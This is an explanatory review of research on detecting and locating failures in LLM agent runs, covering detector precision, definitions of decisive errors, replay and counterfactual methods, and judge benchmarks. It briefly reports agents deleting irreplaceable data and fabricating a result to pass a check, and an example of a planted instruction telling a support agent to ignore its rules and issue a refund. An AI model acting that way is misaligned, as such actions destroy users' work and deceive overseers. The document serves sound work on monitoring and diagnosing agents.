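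In another incident, a system alert entered the chat history as if it were part of the conversation. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told them to change a security setting on their computer.

Tools that look for failures can also fail silently. In the longest-running incident, which went unnoticed for 60 days, the operating system blocked a backup. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. Separately, 67 of the automated checks had passed for months because they were running empty code. Wu discovered this by breaking something on purpose and finding that the new check meant to catch it did not report a failure.

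Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether the checks in place at the time could have caught them. Those checks would have fully caught none of the incidents and given a partial warning for only two. Checks that Wu added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring. Like Advani's classifiers, such checks are good at catching failures that somebody has already found. This helps explain why a person reading the assistant's messages discovered so many of the new failures, although Wu warns that this system may have had an unusually attentive owner.

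### When most runs succeed

The detector in the earlier refund example, with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, had a precision of about 30% when 5% of runs failed. If only 2% of 10,000 refunds fail, the same detector flags 160 of the 200 failures, misses the other 40, and wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 good runs. Its precision drops to 14%.

In general, if *p* is the share of runs that fail, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

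precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table keeps the same detector and changes only the failure rate.

| Share of 10,000 runs that fail | Failures flagged | Good runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 | 995 | 4% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from the first row to the third, while the number of correct flags grows tenfold. A flag from this detector is more likely to be right than wrong only when more than about 11% of runs fail.

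When failures are rare, better recall does little to improve a detector's precision. Consider a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, used where 2% of runs fail. Raising its recall to 100% would bring its precision to only 17%. Cutting its false-alarm rate to 1% instead would bring its precision to 62%.

Agents often fail on benchmarks, which can hide how much a detector's precision drops when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif report that their detectors, which rely partly on the model's internal states, had a precision of 97% or more on a collection where 87% of runs had failed. They calculate that their combined detector, with a recall of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. They recommend using it to rank runs for human review.

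The strongest judge in *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5, would have the same problem. On the harder set, it rejected 90% of the bad recordings but also 28% of the good ones. At those rates, if 2% of runs failed, only about 6% of the runs it flagged would be failures. Lù and colleagues chose that set for its difficulty, so ordinary runs should cause fewer false alarms.

A direct check of the facts can avoid this problem if it rarely flags a good run. Suppose a rule compares the refunded order number with the one the customer gave, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 good runs, perhaps because a customer mistyped the number and corrected it later. If the rule catches 80% of failures and 2% of runs fail, about 94% of its flags are correct.

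## What it means to identify the cause

Once a check of the payment database shows that the refund run failed, the developer will want to know what caused it. Researchers who study agents mean several different things by "cause", and a method that finds one kind of cause may miss another.

Control engineers, who keep machinery such as pumps and boilers working, divided this task into parts decades ago. The International Federation of Automatic Control's glossary, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, repeats definitions that Isermann and Ballé published in 1997. Fault detection establishes which faults are present and when. Fault isolation finds their kind and location, and fault identification finds their size and how they change over time. Diagnosis includes isolation and identification. The textbook *Fault Diagnosis in Information-Poor Systems* also includes finding the cause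 in identification.

When a boiler valve leaks, isolation means finding the valve and identification means measuring the leak. Localizing an agent's failure resembles isolation. An engineer can measure the leak later because the valve keeps leaking, but an agent that picked order 4471 may pick 4417 when given the same prompt again. The nearest equivalents to the size of the leak are how much the mistake raised the chance of failure and how often the agent will repeat it. Measuring either requires more runs.

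### Four kinds of cause

| What a diagnosis may name | Possible answer for the refund run |
|---|---|
| The first mistake | Listing all the customer's orders instead of opening 4417 directly, if the reviewer counts that as a mistake |
| The decisive step | The refund request that names 4471 |
| The responsible component | The model, the scaffold or the lookup service |
| A cause that guides a repair | When two order numbers look alike, the agent pays without comparing its choice with the customer's message |

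To find the first mistake, annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) start from a failing test and trace back through the decisions that led to it until they reach the earliest one. This excludes mistakes that didn't contribute to the failure, such as the many that agents repair themselves. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) instead has its judge find the first point where the run departs from what an ideal agent would have done.

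Reviewers may disagree about what an ideal agent would do. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) gives an example in which one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts starting with code, so they blame different steps. The experts the researchers recruited disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases.

In systems with several agents, the responsible component is usually one of the agents. The annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), for example, named both an agent and a step for each failure. But knowing that the model was at fault at step 3 doesn't tell a developer what to change. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a more helpful format with four parts: the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it occurs, the condition that triggers it, and a correction.

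### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the decisive step a formal definition that many later studies have adopted. Let *τ* be a run, and let *Z*(*τ*) equal 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take the action at step *t*, replace it with a correct one, leave the earlier steps unchanged, and call the resulting run *τ*′(*t*). The original action was a decisive error if

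*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′(*t*)) = 0.

A step can be the cause only if the run failed and would have succeeded with that step's action corrected. When several steps meet this condition, the earliest is defined as the cause.

When Zhang and colleagues correct the action at step *t*, they also have the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the definition very broad, because a run whose later actions are all correct will succeed whenever the goal is still within reach. Suppose the agent mistypes a search at step 1, fixes the typo at step 2 and refunds the wrong order at step 3. Correcting the typo and everything after it produces a success, so the typo counts as decisive, and because it came first, it is the cause under this definition.

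It is very unlikely that the annotators applied the rule this way. According to Zhang and colleagues, they had to pick out the most severe mistakes in each run, and severity was sometimes subjective. The annotators therefore used their own judgment in cases where the formula would have given a bad answer.

Other definitions are stricter about the later steps. *ReCast* (2026) requires the system to reach the goal through its own choices after the action is corrected. *DeFA* (2026) uses a language model to assess whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point and whether continuing from it would have led to success.

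### A planner and a verifier

Suppose the shop divides the work among three agents. A planner picks the wrong order, 4471, a verifier compares the plan with the customer's message and wrongly approves it, and an executor sends the refund. Correcting either the planner or the verifier would have prevented the failure, so both made decisive errors. Under the earliest-step rule, the planner's error counts as the cause because it came first.

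*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also favours blaming the planner in such cases, because it separates the step that introduces an error from later steps that carry it out, pass it on or expose it. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) gives more weight to how the agents respond to problems. It blames the planner for repeating itself despite error signals, but points to the executor if the planner had proposed valid changes of strategy.

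It is fair to blame the planner for introducing the error, but the planner may not be the best component to repair. A better verifier would catch a wrong order number from any source. However, if the verifier read the plan only after the payment, its error would not be decisive, because catching the wrong number then could not prevent the payment.

### Two independent mistakes

Suppose the customer also asks the shop to cancel order 4420. The agent refunds the wrong order at step 3 and cancels the wrong order at step 5. Either mistake alone would have made the run fail. Whether the run has a decisive step depends on how the definition treats the steps after the correction.

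| Later steps | Correct only the refund | Correct only the cancellation | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected as well, as in Zhang and colleagues | Success | Failure | The refund |
| Kept as recorded | Failure | Failure | None |
| Run afresh, as in *ReCast* | Success if the agent now cancels the right order | Failure | The refund, or none |

If the agent cancels the wrong order in three attempts out of ten, the refund will be decisive in about seven out of ten reruns of the later steps, so the result of a single rerun would depend on luck. None of the three treatments ever identifies the cancellation, so a developer who fixes only the decisive step will leave that mistake in place.

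### An agent that stops too soon

In another version of the refund run, the agent finds order 4417, tells the customer the refund is on its way, and stops without requesting it. It has done nothing that needs undoing, and it could still issue the refund from where it left off.

Naagarajan and Streif call this an omission and distinguish it from a harmful action, which makes the goal unreachable. For a harmful action, they look for the earliest database change after which the correct actions can no longer produce the correct result. An omission has no such change, so they label the point where the agent gave up, meaning its handover to a person or its last tool call, and they acknowledge that this is a convention. In their largest set of τ-bench failures, they could confirm a decisive step in only about one in nine.

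### A fault outside the agent's steps

A badly written prompt or tool description can cause errors in many steps. Suppose the refund tool's description contains an incorrect instruction to enter the customer's most recent order. The agent follows the instruction at every step, so it refunds order 4471 because it is the most recent, and it will refund the next customer's most recent order too. *ReCast* limits possible causes to the model's actions, so its definition excludes the tool description.

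*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* handles this case better. Its judge must not blame the model for a bad tool, a broken environment or a dropped instruction, even if the model responded to the problem clumsily. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the test and the environment before blaming an agent. Its method is to change either the agent, the scaffold or the environment, keep the other two fixed, and see whether the failure persists. The shop could rewrite the tool description and run the same requests again. If the wrong refunds stop, the description was at least part of the cause.

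An instruction did not necessarily cause a failure just because the agent received it. *AECG* (2026), which studies written skills that agents reuse, has two judges look for a specific clause that matches what the agent did and contributed to the failure. The judges must also consider other explanations, such as a broken tool or an agent that ignored the instruction, and they may decline to blame any skill.

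### Testing a cause by replay

These definitions all depend on what would have happened if something in the run had been different. A person or a judge reading the trace can only estimate that. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a reader of a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. A developer can test for a cause by replay, which Kapoor and colleagues lacked the resources to try. The developer restores the run to just before a chosen step, changes that step and checks whether the agent now succeeds.

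Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, apply replay to each step of a failed run in turn:

1. A language model reads the step, what came before it and feedback on the failure, and writes *K* lightly edited replacements. The researchers used *K* = 3.
2. The system inserts each replacement and works out the later steps again.
3. A check decides whether the changed run succeeds.
4. If at least one replacement leads to success, the step gets a Causal Responsibility Score of 1. Otherwise it gets 0.

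Bonagiri and colleagues tried this on mathematics, programming, web research and medical research tasks, and repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). Most of the repaired runs had only one or two responsible steps. However, a step that scores 0 may still be responsible, because all three replacements may have been bad.

The successes on the two research benchmarks are also weaker evidence than those on the programming tasks. The system ran the repaired code for the programming tasks, but the research benchmarks had no program to run, so a model predicted whether the repaired run would succeed. The researchers checked samples of those repairs by hand and found that about 91% were correct on one benchmark and 86% on the other.

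The model that wrote the replacements also had access to the correct answer, although its prompt included an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on the web research benchmark and 6 on the medical one. Some replacements may have worked by supplying missing information, regardless of what was wrong with the original step.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a way to measure a step's effect without a corrected action. The developer keeps everything before the chosen step, has the same agent make that decision again, and lets the run continue to the end. Repeating this many times shows how often the run still fails, and the step's effect is the difference between that failure rate and the observed failure.

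In Shah's example, a support agent reads a customer message containing a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent decides to issue the refund in one step and calls the refund tool in the next. Blaming the tool call identifies the step that carried out the decision rather than the step in which the agent made it.

### The refund run in numbers

Suppose the agent chooses which order to refund in one step and requests the refund in the next. The developer restarts the agent many times from each point in the failed run and records how often it succeeds. The figures here are invented.

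| Step in the failed run | Success rate when restarted before the step | Success rate when restarted after the step | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the orders | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 2. Settles on 4471 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 3. Requests the refund for 4471 | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 4. Writes the closing message | 0% | 0% | 0 |

After step 2 the agent still has a 20% chance, because it sometimes rereads the customer's message before paying.

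When the agent redoes step 1, 80% of the replays succeed, even though nothing was wrong with the lookup. The agent also makes every later decision again, including the choice of order, so a correct early step appears to have as large an effect as the step that caused the failure. This problem is called the run-forward confound. Shah deals with it by choosing the latest step at which a fresh decision still makes a measurable difference, called the point of commitment, which is step 3 in this case.

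Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, use the same kind of success rates but compare the rate before each step with the rate after it. They call the step with the largest fall decisive. Here that is step 2, which accounts for 60 of the 80 points lost, or 75% of the responsibility. Step 3 accounts for the other 25%. On a failed run these shares always add up to 100%, although a step that improves the agent's chances gets a negative share.

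If the choice made the request inevitable, the chance of success would be zero after step 2 and the two rules would agree. They disagree most when an agent goes wrong gradually. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the loss, and erosion if no step does. Any single step is a poor summary of an erosion failure.

The table also shows a problem with testing whether any of three replacements works. Suppose the developer rewords step 1 in three harmless ways and the agent makes its later decisions again each time. Each attempt has an 80% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99%. The lookup would then get a Causal Responsibility Score of 1 even though it was faultless.

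*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a placebo to avoid crediting a correction for successes that would have happened without it. The method restores the run twice at the same step, once with the proposed correction and once with the agent's original action, and lets the agent continue five times from each. The correction's score is the difference between the two success rates. A harmless rewording of step 1 would score zero because the agent would succeed 80% of the time with or without it.

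In one case from a simulated online shop, an agent handling compensation for late deliveries failed to send the customer a complete email. Of 13 models asked for a single correction, most rewrote the email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in four or five continuations out of five, compared with one out of five under the placebo. Two models had the agent open an order record at step 34, which worked three times out of five, compared with none under the placebo. Another changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and success fell from three out of five to none.

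Canale and Soulis caution that a correction can work even if it isn't made where the failure began. An agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40 can recover if someone makes it read the policy or corrects the payment. No model's correction worked for five of the 62 failures they studied, and they note that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

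Letting the agent decide again doesn't help when the same fault spoils every attempt. If the lookup service always attaches number 4471 to the customer's item, the agent will fail from every restart point and no step will show an effect. Shen and colleagues treat tasks with a success rate of one in eight or less as having no step to locate, and in their experiment the agent failed all eight attempts at 28 of 150 programming tasks. In such cases the developer has to change something other than the agent's decision. Shah's system also lets the developer replace a tool's result, edit the prompt or substitute another model. If the agent succeeds once it receives a correct list of orders, the lookup service was at fault.

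### Sharing the blame

Shah offers a second method for failures that require two mistakes, as with the planner and the verifier. Suppose each goes wrong 30% of the time, independently of the other, and the shop pays the wrong refund only when both do, as happened in the failed run.

If only the planner decides again, the failure rate falls from 100% to 30%, a drop of 70 percentage points. If only the verifier decides again, the drop is the same. These two effects add up to 140 points, but when both decide again, the failure rate falls to 9%, so there are only 91 points to divide between them.

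The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, removes the double counting. When both agents decide again, the failure rate is 9%. Putting back the planner's mistake raises it by 21 points to 30%, and then putting back the verifier's mistake raises it by 70 points to 100%. In the opposite order, the verifier's mistake adds 21 points and the planner's adds 70. Averaging over the two orders gives each agent 45.5 points, which add up to the full 91-point increase.

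Shah tested the method on an artificial system with a true total of 0.91. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps that mattered and almost nothing to a third that didn't. These tests used simple models with planted causes, so they show that the arithmetic works but not that the method gives reliable answers for real agents.

The rules give three different answers for the same run. Under the earliest-step rule the cause is the planner's error, the point of commitment is the verifier's approval, and the Shapley value divides the blame equally between the two. A developer also has to consider which repair is easier. A short program that compares order numbers might replace the verifier completely, but no such program can make the planner reliable, so it makes sense for the shop to start with the verifier.

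### What replay requires

The developer must first be able to restore the environment as well as the conversation. If the conversation goes back to the moment before the refund but the database still shows the refund as paid, the agent continues in a situation that never existed. Shah does not cover tools with real side effects. A shop would need a test copy of its order and payment systems.

Errors in restoring a copy can be hard to notice, so Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action and check that each response matches the original exactly. When Shen and colleagues applied a similar check to programming runs, they could reconstruct only 70 of 94, because the others printed values that changed each time.

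Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested saved snapshots at 24 points in a simulated environment where tools failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed. Saving that position as well removed every difference.

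None of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined, including *CausalFlow* and *Causal Agent Replay*, had a reported measurement of how often it agreed with the original run. It is unclear how much this matters for diagnosis, because the differences in their own test never changed the final result and they did not test an agent run by a language model.

Replay also takes many runs. In the refund example, an agent that redoes step 3 succeeds 20% of the time. With only five replays, a developer has a one-in-three chance of seeing no successes (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and wrongly concluding that the run was already bound to fail. Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 continuations for each failed run. Few developers will run that many for a single wrong refund, though they might for a failure that keeps recurring.

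Finally, replay requires a reliable way to tell whether each run succeeded. If the expected answer is wrong, as it was in some τ-Bench Airline tasks, a change that makes the agent give that wrong answer will be mistaken for the repair.

### One failure or a recurring weakness

Even a careful replay explains only one run, so it may show that choosing 4471 caused this failure without showing whether the agent often confuses similar numbers. The shop needs to know how often this happens because a rare mistake may not justify a new check on every payment.

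*ProbeAgent* tests whether a mistake recurs by giving the same agent new tasks. It starts from an explanation of one failure, keeps the condition that supposedly triggered the mistake, and changes the subject, data or output format. For the refund run, the new tasks might involve two similar invoice numbers or two similar booking codes. A language model then judges whether the agent made the same mistake.

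Huang and colleagues require at least three sibling tasks before they reach a verdict. If the mistake recurs in two-thirds of them or more, they attribute it to the agent's behaviour. If it recurs in none, they call it specific to the original task, and anything in between counts as weak evidence. Of the 119 explanations they tested, 20 met the standard for agent behaviour, 26 recurred weakly and 48 did not recur. The other 25 had too few sibling tasks.

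A mistake that does not recur may still be a real weakness. If an agent confuses similar numbers in 10% of its runs and attempts each of three sibling tasks three times, there is a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that it won't make the mistake in any of the nine attempts. The mistake may also fail to recur because the original explanation was wrong and the sibling tasks preserved the wrong condition. Recurrence doesn't prove that the mistake caused the original failure either, because *ProbeAgent* does not replay that run with the mistake corrected.

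The sibling tasks need checking too. *ProbeAgent* first confirms that a reference solution passes each new task and that doing nothing fails it. In 1,451 rounds of building tasks, a separate reviewer rejected 638 candidates that had already passed this check. The most common defect, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. An agent could avoid the suspected mistake by taking the shortcut, which would make a real weakness look like a one-off failure.

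## How accurately people and models locate the cause

Replay can take hundreds of runs for a single failure, so most developers will have a person or a language model read the trace and name the faulty step. Researchers measure how well models do this by comparing their answers with the steps human annotators marked. The scores therefore depend on what the annotators were looking for and how much they agreed with each other.

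### Who&When

This line of research began in 2025 with Who&When, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks were questions that required web research or work with files. In 126 runs, an algorithm assembled a team of agents for the question, and these runs lasted at most ten steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and lasted up to 130 steps.

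Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The work took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. To check whether an agent had missed something on a website, they had to visit the site. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. The dataset's answer key contains only the agreed step, so a model gets no credit for naming a step that one of the experts initially preferred.

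Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a judge:

- All-at-once: the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step-by-step: the judge reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then receives only that half, and continues until one step is left.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the all-at-once method was best at naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. The step-by-step method was best at naming the step, but averaged only 14.2%. Zhang and colleagues put the accuracy of random guessing for steps at 19.1% in the short runs and 4.2% in the long ones, so the all-at-once method was worse than random guessing at naming the step in the short runs. The accuracy of all three methods fell close to zero on logs of more than 90 steps.

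The judges were more useful in aggregate. Across the Magentic-One runs, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault, which may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve.

Newer models do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52.4% of the short runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of the long ones. The test sets contained 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so a single long run changes the score by 3.6 points. Smaller models still do much worse. In *ReCast*, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 32% on the short runs and 19% on the long ones.

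Scores rise a great deal if near misses count. In *DeFA*, step-by-step judging came within three steps of the labelled step in about 60% of all 184 runs. That seven-step window covers most of a ten-step run, so a near miss is less impressive in short runs. In a 130-step run, though, narrowing the search to seven steps would save a developer a lot of reading.

### First mistakes in longer runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by more recent agents, which worked at the command line (1,851 runs), repaired software (565) or analysed biological data (102). Annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, meaning the earliest decision that changed something, was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and took the task off course.

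Two annotators labeled each run independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether the run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. A third annotator settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs still unresolved, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. On the biology runs, the annotators also saw a language model's suggestions. They had instructions to check each step themselves, but seeing the same suggestions could still have raised their agreement.

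In Rahman and colleagues' study, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In 38.5% of those runs, a language model that read the agents' reasoning found that they never acknowledged their first mistake. Agents in Duan and colleagues' study repaired a larger share of errors, roughly half, but that study counted each repaired error rather than only completed tasks.

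Within a given kind of work, noticing a mistake made little difference to whether an agent succeeded. Agents repairing software overlooked 76% of their first mistakes, yet about three-quarters of their runs succeeded whether or not they had noticed. Agents at the command line usually noticed, but fewer than a fifth of their runs succeeded. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of work to feedback, since a failing software test reveals a mistake and a passing one confirms the repair. They describe these findings as directional because the samples are small.

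One mistake also tends to lead to others. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software repair and 5.3% at the command line. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. A judge reading a failed run therefore has to pick out the original mistake from the many that follow from it. About 43% of failed runs had no original mistake because the failure built up gradually, and the analyses of first mistakes leave those runs out.

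### Damage in runs that passed

Rahman and colleagues also searched every run for unsafe actions, including runs the benchmarks had scored as solved. A keyword search found candidates, and a language model assessed each one in context. The main judge model flagged 65 actions as unsafe. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. Most of the actions overwrote files, deleted data or destroyed databases.

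One agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The deletion erased weeks of computation, but the benchmark scored the run as solved. Another agent passed its outcome check with a result it had fabricated instead of computing.

Only between 3 and 14 of roughly 1,150 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them. Because an agent can do serious damage in the same step that advances its task, the labels for ordinary mistakes would not have exposed many of the unsafe actions. Of these actions, 54% occurred in steps labelled correct.

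### Six judges and a small verifier

Rahman and colleagues drew on these runs to build TRAVERSE, a 1,423-run benchmark, and had six models either name the first mistake or answer that there was none. The table gives the percentage of failed runs in which each model named the exact step, with the percentage within three steps in brackets.

| Judge | Software repair | Command line | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
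| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 (45.8) | 29.9 (53.2) | 57.9 (81.6) |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1 (30.7) | 32.2 (54.2) | 50.0 (81.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 (17.3) | 24.6 (41.9) | 39.5 (76.3) |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 (48.7) | 32.3 (53.5) | 63.2 (79.0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 (31.5) | 27.7 (46.8) | 36.8 (84.2) |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1 (32.4) | 22.7 (39.9) | 52.6 (84.2) |

The biology scores are higher partly because those runs are short, and they rest on only 38 failures.

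Some of the low scores on software repair come from failures the judge never detected, since a judge can't locate the first mistake in a run it doesn't flag. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 31.7% of the failed software runs. Among the runs it flagged, it named the right step about 23% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Missed failures explain much less of the low scores on command-line tasks, where five of the six judges flagged more than 90% of failed runs but named the wrong step in about two-thirds or more of them.

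Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it, but their detection scores are weaker evidence for this than they look. The best F1 scores were 69.9 on software repair and 88.2 on command-line tasks, but so many runs had failed that labeling every run a failure would have scored 67.5 and 85.7.

The team then trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to locate mistakes. It is about a hundredth of the size of Qwen 3.5-397B, one of the open judges in the table. The training had three stages:

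1. The human labels identified the wrong steps without explaining them, so Gemini 3 Flash received each run with its labels and wrote an explanation for every step. The researchers kept only explanations whose verdicts matched the labels.
2. Scout learned to reproduce these analyses for 1,904 runs.
3. Scout wrote four analyses of its own for each run, and reinforcement learning favoured the ones whose verdicts came closest to the labels.

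The reward in the last stage had to discourage an easy trick. Suppose a failed run has 30 steps, three of them wrong. A verifier that calls every step correct gets all the correct steps right and none of the wrong ones, which averages to 50%. Rahman and colleagues multiplied the two shares instead, so the same verifier earns zero for its step verdicts. On a failed run the full reward was:

reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps recognised × share of wrong steps caught) + 0.3 if the verdict on the whole run is right

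A verifier that catches two of the three wrong steps and clears 24 of the 27 correct ones earns 0.71.

Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the far larger judges, including in biology runs, which were absent from its training. The researchers also had Scout choose, from several attempts at the same task, the one it rated most likely to be correct. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same attempts, reached 84.3%. Scout's gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified (75.6% to 78.0%) and in biology (50.1% to 53.2%). These results measure how well Scout ranks whole runs, and it could do that well even if it often named the wrong step.

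### Breaking the judgement into small checks

A judge that reads a long trace in one go has to keep track of the policy, the tool descriptions and everything the agent has seen. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, divide the work into small checks and give the results to the judge as evidence. Applied to the refund run, their method would work like this:

1. Software converts the trace into a standard format.
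2. A language model derives constraints from the tool descriptions and the shop's policy, and adds others based on the customer's request and the steps so far. One constraint might be that a refund request must carry the order number the customer gave.
3. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies, such as a call to the refund tool. A program checks the constraint if it concerns exact values, and a language model checks it if it concerns meaning.
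4. Every violation goes into a log with its evidence, which here would be the customer's 4417 and the agent's 4471.
5. A judge reads the run, the log and a checklist of nine failure types, then names the step and the type. It can overrule a violation that the context explains.

Barke and colleagues tested how accurately a model locates the cause of failure, using 170 failed runs from 11 settings. People had spent 62.5 hours in total labelling the first failure in each run from which the agent did not recover. The table gives the percentage of runs in which GPT-5 named the labelled step, averaged over three repetitions.

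| Source of the runs | Runs | Judge alone | With checklist and violations | Best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | 39 | 29.9 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| Flash, cloud-service incidents | 42 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6 | 35.6 | 36.4 |
| Samples from two earlier datasets | 45 | 51.9 | 61.5 | 61.5 |

Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over prior work, but this is a relative gain over an adapted version of the Who&When method. The method gained about ten points over the same judge without the constraints on two sets of runs, and little or nothing on the others. The best configuration also varied, and for the Flash runs it was the checklist with no violations. Those runs have a median of three steps, so the constraints had little to narrow down.

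Violations can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly believed that a PDF had downloaded and planned around it. The judge blamed a safety block at step 51, which was a real problem but resulted from that earlier mistake. In the refund run, if the lookup service had supplied the wrong number, there would still be a violation on the payment request, and the judge would have to trace the mistake back to the lookup.

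### Looking inside the judge

Two studies from October 2026 looked for the faulty step in a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it reads a trace. In one, Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to use these activations to tell the step labelled as faulty from the others. When prompted, Qwen 7B, a small open model, named the right step in at most 14.3% of the short Who&When runs, while a probe on the same model's activations found it in 47.6%. On the long runs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%.

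Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. They attribute it to a weak connection between the parts of the model that pick out the faulty step and the parts that write the answer. When they strengthened that connection by hand, which they call grafting, Qwen 7B's accuracy on the short runs rose to 30.2%. This supports their explanation, since the model itself then gave better answers. The probe's advantage over the prompted model is harder to interpret because only the probe had learned from labelled runs, so some of that advantage may come from learning the annotators' habits.

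*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, a method meant to avoid the need to label individual steps. SOAP starts with a collection of runs that are known to have failed, with no labels for where they went wrong. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so SOAP uses the collection to learn what ordinary steps look like in a model's activations, then scores each new step by how poorly it fits that pattern.

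The worst-fitting step is often a consequence of the mistake, not the mistake itself. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the following steps trying to recover. SOAP addresses this by passing part of a later step's score back to earlier steps, based on the model's attention to each of them as it processes the later step. This raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short Who&When runs, but by only 0.4 points on CORRECT-Error, a larger dataset.

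With Qwen3.5-9B as the model, SOAP scored 34.5% on the long Who&When runs, compared with 21.8% for the best prompting method. SOAP still needs some labelled runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a fifth of each dataset, with labels, to choose settings such as which components of the activations to examine. The choice of components matters a great deal. Using the strongest components instead of the selected ones gave 12.7% on the short runs, before any scores were passed back.

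### A rule that reads nothing

An accuracy of 50% means little if a trivial rule can match it. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always names the last step of a run as the cause. On three sets of failed τ-bench runs, it was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, more often than any other method they tested, including a GPT-4o judge.

The rule works because most of these agents failed by giving up. Naagarajan and Streif label such runs at the point where the agent gives up, which is usually the last step. Some runs had only one action, so the last step was the only possible answer. On two other sets, where more agents failed by making a harmful change, the rule's accuracy fell to 15% and 41%.

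In a replay of 596 failures, only 66 (11.1%) had a turning point, a step that made success impossible. In the other 530, the task was still achievable when the agent stopped. The share with a turning point was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. In separate tests on other benchmarks, it ranged from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% for telecom support. On a subset of 38 failures with a confirmed turning point, the best rule based on position alone scored 44.2%, about the same as guessing (42.5%).

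The 530 failures had causes that this replay could not detect, because it tests only whether success was still possible. For example, it would miss a misread policy that led the agent to give up three steps later. Rerunning the agent and measuring its chance of success might identify a decisive step in some of those runs.

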